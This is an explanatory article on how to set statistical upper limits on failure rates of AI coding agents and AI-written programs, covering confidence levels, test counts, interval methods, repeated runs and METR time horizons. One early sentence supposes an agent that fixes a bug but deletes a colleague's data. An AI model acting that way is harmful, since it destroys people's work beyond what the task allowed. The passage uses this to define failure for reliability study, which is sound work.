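# Statistical Demonstration of AI Coding Reliability: Methods and Limits

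## What a reliability claim about AI-written code says

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read, write, run and repair code over many steps. Its work can range from a script that renames files to software that controls machinery, and someone has to decide how far to trust each result. Statistical demonstration is one way to decide. A tester runs the agent, or a program it wrote, on a sample of the work, counts the failures, and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate in use. Engineers have long done this for physical equipment and conventional software, and most of the theory comes from that work.

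A statistical demonstration of reliability produces a claim such as "On maintenance requests like those this company received last year, the agent delivers a wrong change at most 1% of the time, at 95% confidence." The claim has four parts: a definition of failure (a wrong change), a description of the work (requests like last year's), a failure probability (at most 1%) and a confidence level (95%). If any part is missing, nobody can check the others.

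### The parts of a claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the definition of failure for AI systems must cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong output. Such conduct includes policy violations, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. By that standard, an agent that fixes a bug but deletes a colleague's data in the process has failed. Finished programs also need a definition of failure. Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, separate dangerous failures, which can leave safety equipment unable to do its job, from safe ones, which cannot. This distinction is hard to apply to brakes, since braking hard for no reason on a motorway can also kill people.

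The description of the work is called the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the tasks or inputs that the system will meet in real use. Changing the profile can greatly change the overall success rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a toy example in which an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts at hard tasks and 80% of attempts at easy ones. If three quarters of the work is hard, its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If three quarters is easy, the rate is 65%. The same applies to conventional software. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, so "the reliability of a program" is a loose way of referring to its reliability in a particular environment.

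A claim also has to identify which system it covers. Pan and colleagues call for measured results for the exact configuration in use, and fresh tests of the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow changes. They argue that an average benchmark score measures capability, and that a reliability claim also needs a definition of failure, a stated range of conditions and documented evidence.

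A reliability claim ends with two numbers. The failure probability, p, is the chance of failure on one randomly drawn task or occasion of use, and the confidence level describes how strong the evidence is for that figure. Regulators sometimes ask for both. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2020 draft guidance, *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors*, recommends a design specification of 99.999% successful injection with 95% confidence, according to the regulatory-affairs organisation RAPS. To meet it, tests must show with 95% confidence that p is at most one in 100,000.

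### The agent and the program it wrote

A reliability claim about AI-written code can be a *task-level claim*, about the probability that an agent completes a new coding task correctly, or a *program-level claim*, about how often one finished program fails in use. Establishing one does not establish the other. For example, knowing that an agent completes 99% of coding tasks correctly does not show that a car braking controller it wrote meets a requirement to fail no more than once in a billion hours.

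A high task-completion score does not show that an agent's code is reliable, because a task usually counts as complete when the code passes the tester's checks. Two agents could both score 99% at writing vehicle controllers, even if agent A's passing controllers contain no faults and agent B's each contain a fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours of driving. The checks are too short to reveal these faults, yet agent B's controllers fail 100,000 times more often than a requirement of one failure per billion hours allows.

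Better checks would not close the gap, because the task-level figure is an average over many programs and the car contains only one. Even if "correct" meant that a controller meets the billion-hour target, a 99% success rate would leave a 1% chance that this controller is a bad one, and it would not measure how bad the bad ones are. If they fail once in 100 hours, the average failure rate over everything the agent writes is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one failure in 10,000 hours, however good the other 99% are. Littlewood made the same objection to judging human-written software by the quality of its development process. Even extensive evidence about a process would concern the reliability to expect on average, and actual programs vary around that average.

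One program's reliability also doesn't establish the reliability of the agent that wrote it. A controller that has run for a billion hours without trouble is a single example of the agent's work. The agent may have produced it after forty failed attempts, or may be good at control loops and poor at databases. Even an agent that fails nineteen tasks in twenty will occasionally write an excellent program.

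### Several attempts at the same task

An agent's choices are partly random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Task-level claims therefore involve chance both in which task arrives and in how the attempt goes. Two measures with easily confused names describe what happens over repeated attempts.

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, three attempts give

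- pass@3 = 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%
- pass^3 = 0.9³ = 72.9%

and at ten attempts pass@10 is within one part in ten billion of certainty, while pass^10 has dropped to 35%. The same agent looks nearly perfect or rather poor depending on which of the two a report quotes. *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark that introduced pass^k, associates pass@k with tasks such as code generation that have good verification, for instance unit tests. That condition matters. Ten attempts with one good program among them are useful only to somebody who can tell which one is good. For unattended work, where every attempt goes into service, pass^k is the relevant figure.

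Testers estimate both by running each task n times and counting the successes. The estimate of pass^k for a task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 2, 36 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two successes, which gives 80%. Testers then average the estimates over all tasks.

An average success rate can hide differences between tasks, which the 90% example assumed away. An agent that averages 90% might have a 90% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest. In the second case, pass@k and pass^k both stay at 90% however large k becomes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 attempts at each of 507 business-workflow tasks (not coding). GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts. If every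 task had been equally hard for it and every attempt independent, its pass^20 would have been 0.5831²⁰, or about 0.002%. Its measured pass^20 was 46.89%, so its failures must be heavily concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model in the test, but its pass^20 was 17.60%.

### Why a program that never wears out has a failure rate

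A finished program has none of the agent's randomness. In the simple case, it gives the same output every time for the same input and state, and its code doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli grant in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that "software reliability" is meaningless in this sense, because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, the precise statement of what it must do.

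The randomness in a program's failures comes from its inputs. The faults are in the code from the start, but the program fails only when an input triggers one of them. For example, the braking controller might miscalculate only if a wheel sensor drops out while the car rolls backwards on ice. It will miscalculate every time that happens, but when it happens is a matter of chance. The program's failure probability p is the total probability, under the operational profile, of the inputs that make it fail. Because p depends on the operational profile, identical code can have different values of p in a car in Norway and a car in Egypt.

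Littlewood adds that many software failures look nondeterministic in practice because they depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs are doing on the same computer. Faults also differ enormously in how often their triggers occur. He reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

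Getting from failures per input to failures per hour takes a little algebra. If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same probability p, independently, then it gets through t hours without failing with probability (1 − p)^(Kt). Its chance of failing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp),

so for small p the failure rate is simply K × p per hour. Butler and Finelli mention 10 to 100 cycles per second as ordinary for real-time control. At ten per second the braking controller processes 36,000 inputs an hour, and a limit of one failure in a billion hours becomes a limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input. The agent that wrote it fails on one task in a hundred.

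### The usual targets

The billion-hour figure is real. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and Rausand lists braking systems among the equipment it covers. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the second edition is current and the third is expected in early 2027. The corresponding document for aircraft is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

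| Requirement | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure condition | – | about 10⁻⁹ or less, per flight hour |

A demand is one occasion on which a system has to do its job. The per-demand column is for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system used no more than once a year. The per-hour column is for equipment in frequent or continuous use, including brakes, and covers only dangerous failures. The British safety regulator HSE treats 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate anyone may claim for such a system, so the braking controller in the example is at that limit. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷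 per hour.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, but a standard that strict can make sense for cars because a million cars that each drive an hour a day accumulate a billion hours in under three years.

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA does not accept the number alone as proof of compliance if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe. The target applies to a failure condition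 of the aircraft, while regulators judge the aircraft's software largely by how its makers developed and checked it.

### What the confidence level means

No finite test can establish p exactly. Suppose an agent attempts 300 tasks, drawn at random from the operational profile, and gets them all right. Its true failure probability might be zero, or it might be 0.5% and the agent was lucky. An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete all 300 tasks correctly with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, and an agent with a higher failure rate would do so less often. The tester therefore reports that p is at most 1%, at 95% confidence.

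The 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct limit. If a thousand testers each drew a fresh sample and calculated a limit by the same rule, at least about 950 of the limits would be correct, whatever the real value of p. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent's p lies below 1%, because this school of statistics treats p as a fixed but unknown number, so any one limit is either right or wrong.

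"99% reliable" describes how often the agent succeeds, while "99% confident" describes how often the testing method avoids overstating that reliability. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, its failure rate p can be claimed to be below 0.23% at 50% confidence, below 1% at 95%, or below 1.5% at 99%. Higher confidence from the same evidence always means a weaker claim about the agent, so a reliability figure is ambiguous without its confidence level.

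Many people would rather have a direct statement of the probability that p is below 1%, which Bayesian statistics can provide. The analyst first has to choose a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test, and then updates it with the results. For example, if p can only be 0.1% or 2%, an assessor who began by thinking the two values equally likely will be 99.7% sure that p is 0.1% after 300 tasks without a failure. An assessor who began with 99 to 1 odds in favor of 2% will be only 76% sure. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the assessors chose different priors. The choice of prior matters most when test data are scarce.

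Littlewood cites a Bayesian result for programs in continuous use. After a program has run for some length of time without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running for the same length again before it fails. One way to derive this is to start with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving t more is then t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. By the same formula, a braking controller would need to run for about a billion hours without failure before its chance of failing in the next hour fell to one in a billion.

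## How many tests a claim needs

A run of 300 clean tasks is enough for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, and a short calculation gives the number for any other claim. An agent that fails on each task with probability p, independently of how it did on the others, completes n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a limit on p at confidence level C, the run must be long enough that an agent exactly at the limit would complete it with probability at most 1 − C:

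(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.01) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tasks. When the limit p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so n is about 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors use it in reverse. After n operations without a particular complication, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because some had begun to claim complication rates of zero.

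| Limit on p | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests, because the confidence level enters the formula through a logarithm. A limit ten times lower, however, requires ten times as many tests. At one test per second, the three billion tests in the bottom row would take 95 years.

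The formula assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the operational profile, that the agent stays the same throughout, and that the grader never accepts a wrong answer.

A clean run of fixed length also carries less information about rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far 520 clean results should shift the odds between a failure rate and half that rate. The paper covers tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for code. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean results shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even 100,000 clean, independent tests can't shift the odds by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

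### Allowing some failures

A tester can let the agent fail a few times and still make the same claim, at the price of a longer test. The probability of c or fewer failures in n tasks is the binomial sum

P(at most c failures) = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c.

The tester chooses c in advance and finds the smallest n that makes this sum 5% or less when p is at the limit. With one failure allowed and a limit of 1%, the sum has two terms, 0.99ⁿ for no failures and n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ for exactly one. It first drops below 5% at n = 473, which is 174 more tasks than are needed when no failures are allowed. The proportional increase is similar for looser claims. In *Binomial Distribution* (2010), a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, Collins calculates that demonstrating 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 29 tests with no failures or 46 with one.

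The longer test is often worth running, because a short one rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of passing a test that requires 299 tasks without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need to fail no more than about once in 2,800 tasks, a rate 28 times lower than the limit.

Passing any test in the next table supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that p is at most 1%. The tests differ in how often they pass an agent whose p is actually that low.

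| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.5% | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |

*Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a text on testing components, describes the same trade-off, in which the zero-failure test is quicker and cheaper but one failure can end the demonstration. The test suits a developer who expects the agent's failure rate to be far below the claimed limit. A developer who expects a rate of half the limit should budget for well over a thousand tasks. A failed demonstration doesn't show that the agent is bad, because one failure in 299 tasks is an observed rate of 0.33%, which leaves open whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

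### Three failures in 500 tasks

Often the tester has already run a fixed set of tasks and wants to know what claim the result supports. Suppose an agent fails 3 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues. The observed failure rate is 0.6%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate p is the value at which three or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%.

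An agent that succeeds on 99.4% of 500 tasks, failing three, has not shown 99% reliability at 95% confidence. If its true failure rate were 1.54%, the chances of zero, one, two and three failures would be about 0.04%, 0.33%, 1.29% and 3.35%, which add up to 5%. So we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is at most about 1.5%. Collins's tables give a limit of 0.60% for no failures in 500 tasks, 0.95% for one and 1.25% for two, so a claim of 99% reliability allows at most one failure.

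Statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% limit. For three failures in 500, that limit is 1.74%. A tester who wants only a 95% upper limit needs the one-sided version.

### Four ways to calculate the limit

The method just used is the Clopper–Pearson limit, also called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly. Its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, whatever the true p. Three other methods are common.

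The *normal approximation* treats the observed failure rate, p̂, as if it followed a bell curve. For a one-sided 95% limit it is

p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The *Wilson* method also uses a bell curve, but works out its width at each candidate value of p and not at the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.645, gives an upper limit of

[p̂ + z²/2n + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

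The *Beta posterior* is a Bayesian method. If the analyst starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, then after f failures and s successes the posterior for p is Beta(f + 1, s + 1). The 95% limit is the value with 95% of this distribution below it. The Jeffreys prior, also popular, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives Beta(f + ½, s + ½).

| Method | Upper 95% limit, 0 failures in 500 | Upper 95% limit, 3 failures in 500 |
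|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1.17% |
| Wilson | 0.54% | 1.49% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 0.38% | 1.40% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.60% | 1.54% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.60% | 1.54% |

The zero in the first row is the normal approximation's worst defect. After a perfect score, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, the interval has no width, and the formula implies that the agent can never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this happening on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the normal approximation for large samples.)

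Bowyer and colleagues then measured how often the intervals miss the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes, 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 tests. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also fell short. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

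The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and it overstates the method's coverage when an agent is very reliable. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of a perfect score on 100 tasks. A perfect score shrinks the interval to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy of 99.5%, so the actual coverage for this agent is about 39%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Beta methods to Clopper–Pearson, whose intervals they consider wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, likewise recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples. This is good advice for reporting an informative two-sided interval for an ordinary benchmark score, but it works poorly for reliability demonstrations, which need an upper limit on a small p. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion*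 (2009) explains that one-sided limits can be harder to get right because the distribution of results is lopsided.

If the true p is just above 0.38%, the agent has a nearly 15% chance of completing all 500 tasks, in which case the Jeffreys limit in the table is too low. At that p, the "95%" limit is wrong nearly three times as often as it should be. The Wilson limit is too low nearly 7% of the time when p is just above 0.54%. Both methods are too cautious at other values of p, but the tester doesn't know p. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice when a safety decision depends on the limit.

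The limits in the two Beta rows also differ by more than a third after a perfect score, although both priors are meant to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point about events that have not yet occurred, and recommends a prior that represents what the analyst knows. With three failures, the two limits are much closer. The uniform prior is more cautious here, and it nearly matches Clopper–Pearson because it has the same effect on the upper limit as one additional successful task.

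### Stopping at a favorable moment

All of these limits assume that the tester decided how many tasks to run before seeing any results. Suppose instead that a tester plans 299 tasks, the agent fails one, and the tester then runs another 174 because 473 tasks with one failure would support the same claim. The agent passes all 174, and the tester reports success.

Each plan on its own would pass an agent with a 1% failure rate no more than 5% of the time. Combining them raises the figure to 7.6%, of which 5.0% comes from a clean first run and 2.6% from one failure in the first 299 tasks followed by 174 successes. If the tester also allows two failures in 628 tasks and three in 773, the figure reaches 10.7%. A tester who kept extending the test after every failure, without limit, would eventually pass an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time.

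Yet testers have good reason to look at results early, because agent runs cost money and 50 tasks may be enough to identify a clearly bad agent. *Sequential testing* lets the tester check after every task and stop at will, using limits that account for the repeated checks. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply one such tool, the confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a single sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each task, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the tester can stop after any task.

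One way to build such a guarantee is to bet against the hypothesis that the agent is bad. To show that p is below 1%, start with a stake of 1. After each success, multiply it by 0.995/0.99, and after each failure, multiply it by 0.005/0.01, or one half. These ratios compare how likely each outcome would be at a failure rate of 0.5% and at 1%. If p really is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1,

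so the game is fair, and if p is higher the game is a losing one. A result known as Ville's inequality limits how lucky a gambler can get in such games. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. When it does reach 20, the tester can stop and claim that p is below 1% at 95% confidence.

Passing this test takes 595 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 138 more, but an agent with p = 0.5% is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,940 tasks on average. The zero-failure test corresponds to the most aggressive bet, which multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 after each success and loses everything at the first failure. That stake reaches 20 after 299 successes. A tester can choose any bet between these two, but must choose it before seeing the result it applies to.

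### Reporting the best of many agents

Testing many agents and reporting only the best one creates a similar problem. Suppose a company tries 20 agents, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives each its own 299 tasks. Each agent has about a 5% chance of completing every task without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company reports only that agent, the result will look like a valid demonstration to customers, even though the evidence doesn't support the claim. The same problem arises if the company tries 20 prompts for one model, tries 20 versions of the surrounding tools, or reruns the whole test 20 times.

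The simplest correction divides the permitted error equally among the candidates. With 20 agents and a total error of 5%, each gets 0.25%, so the tester calculates each limit at 99.75% confidence. The chance of at least one wrong limit can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. The correction requires surprisingly few extra tasks because the number needed again depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. Each of the 20 agents needs 597 clean tasks instead of 299, and with 1,000 agents each would need 986.

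A company needs fewer tests if it only wants to make a claim about the winner. It can choose the winner on one set of tasks and then test that agent alone on a fresh random sample, for which the usual 299 tests are enough. This works only if the company does it once. If the winner fails and the company runs a fresh test on the runner-up, it is again testing several candidates and has to divide the allowed error between them.

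Testing programs that rewrite themselves involves both early stopping and choosing among many candidates. In each round, the program produces several edited versions of itself, tests them against the current version and keeps at most one. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that controls the error over the whole process. The procedure runs every version on the same tasks in the same random order, so each result for the current version can be used in every comparison. It allots half of a round's permitted error to accepting a version that improves less than required, and divides that half equally among the candidates. The other half covers concluding that no version is good enough when one is. The permitted errors for all rounds must add up to no more than the overall limit. For a limit of 5%, a tester could allow 2.5% in the first round,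 1.25% in the second, and keep halving.

The procedure also reduces the number of tests needed. Wang and colleagues tried it on six recorded sequences in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. By using results from earlier rounds to predict new ones, the procedure reached a correct verdict in every round while using an average of 19.4% of the scores. They also applied it to coding agents from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, in order of submission date. Its guarantee covers comparisons on a fixed set of tasks. A version that beats its predecessor on the benchmark's 500 tasks may still fail far more than 1% of new ones, so a claim about new tasks needs a separate random sample of them.

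## Choosing the tasks and counting repeated runs

A random sample of tasks supports a claim only about the population it came from. If a tester draws 299 tasks at random from a company's past maintenance requests and the agent completes them all, the 1% limit applies to requests of the same kinds in the same proportions.

Suppose also that a tenth of the requests are database migrations, and that the sample contains 30 of them. For migrations alone, the tester has only 30 clean tasks, which give a limit of 9.5%. That limit applies if the company later gives the agent nothing but migrations.

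For smaller changes in the mixture, the tester can compare each type's share of the work in use with its share of the test population. If no share has grown by more than a factor w, the failure probability in use is at most w times that on the test population. When migrations grow from 10% to 30% of the work, w is 3, and a 1% limit on the failure probability becomes 3%. The rule holds only if each type of task is as hard as before, and it gives no limit if the new work includes a type that the test population lacked.

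Leaving tasks out also changes the population. A tester who skips vague or hard-to-grade requests can make a claim only about clear, gradable ones. Most published results are especially limited in this way because they come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that somebody wrote or selected for the purpose.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

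If the earlier agent, which failed 3 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, fails the same three every time, then after enough reruns the tester knows its benchmark accuracy almost exactly. But the reruns don't lower the 1.5% limit on its failure rate for similar new tasks, because a different 500 tasks might have included more that it cannot do.

The usual way to calculate a standard error (the typical size of the error in an average) is to divide the standard deviation of the scores by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions) but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A task-level claim about new work needs generalized accuracy,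 and even that covers only tasks "similar" to the benchmark's. If the benchmark's makers picked the tasks by hand, nobody can say exactly what population they represent.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple model of this type, the probability p that AI model j answers question i correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

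ln(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ − dᵢ

The analyst treats the task difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates everything together. Keller and colleagues did this with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and obtained narrower intervals than simpler methods give. The benchmarks cover graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles and general knowledge in several languages, but not coding. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the difficulty curve. A slightly wrong shape may do little harm when estimating an average score. It could matter much more for a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, because the failures then come from the hardest tasks, where there are few data.

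The statistical model also separates two sources of variance in the results. Results vary between questions because some are harder than others, and within a question because the same AI model can get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. NIST gives the example of two sets of puzzles, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. The table questions varied more in difficulty than the logic questions, but repeated attempts at the same table question gave more consistent results.

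### Repeated runs

The share of the variance that lies between tasks equals the correlation r between two runs of the same task. A rerun is as informative as a new task if r is 0, and it duplicates the first result if r is 1.

Suppose a tester runs each of N tasks m times, and a single result has variance σ². The average over one task's m runs has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, and averaging over N tasks divides this by N. An average of n independent tests would have variance σ²/n. The two are equal when n is

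N·m / (1 + (m − 1)r),

which is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information. For 40 tasks run 25 times each with r = 0.6, it is 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.6) = 1,000 / 15.4, or about 65.

| Runs of each of 40 tasks | Total runs | Effective sample size (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 59 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 65 |
| Unlimited | – | 67 |

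As the number of reruns grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds N/r, which is 67 here. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

If all 1,000 runs succeed, a tester who treats them as independent will claim a failure rate below 0.3%. Treating them as 65 tests raises that limit to about 4.5%. This figure is rough, because the formula describes the variance of an average, and r can't be estimated from runs that all succeed. The safe choice is to count each task once. Forty tasks without a failure support a limit of 7.2%, which is valid for any r and is 24 times the 0.3% figure.

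Some repetition can still be worth paying for, since writing and checking a new task often costs far more than running an old one again. For a fixed budget, the most precise average comes from running each task about

√[(cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − r)/r]

times. If a new task costs as much as 50 runs and r is 0.6, the best number is about six.

Different tasks can also be correlated, for example when they come from the same code repository or template. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for such data. The calculation takes every pair of tasks in the same group, multiplies their scores' differences from the average, and adds these products to the usual variance. If an AI model tends to get a whole group right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

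The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Dividing the number of questions by the square of this ratio shows that they were about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of 250 math problems, each given in ten languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test.

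Repeated runs are strongly correlated on coding tasks too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzed the attempts of 26 AI models at 228 software tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. The expected share would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the model and task length.

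Miller advises against trying to get rid of the variation within tasks by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature it always picks its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples. The tester would also be measuring a different configuration from the one in use.

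### Time horizons

The 228 software tasks belong to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It uses them to estimate *time horizons*, perhaps the best-known measure of what coding agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

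To measure the human time, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses estimates. The agents then attempt each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. METR gives an equation equivalent to

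P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At p = 80%, for example, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The method allows for clustering. The tasks fall into about 80 families, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts. The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

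The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found in November that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model, but reliability claims are about individual models.

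Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

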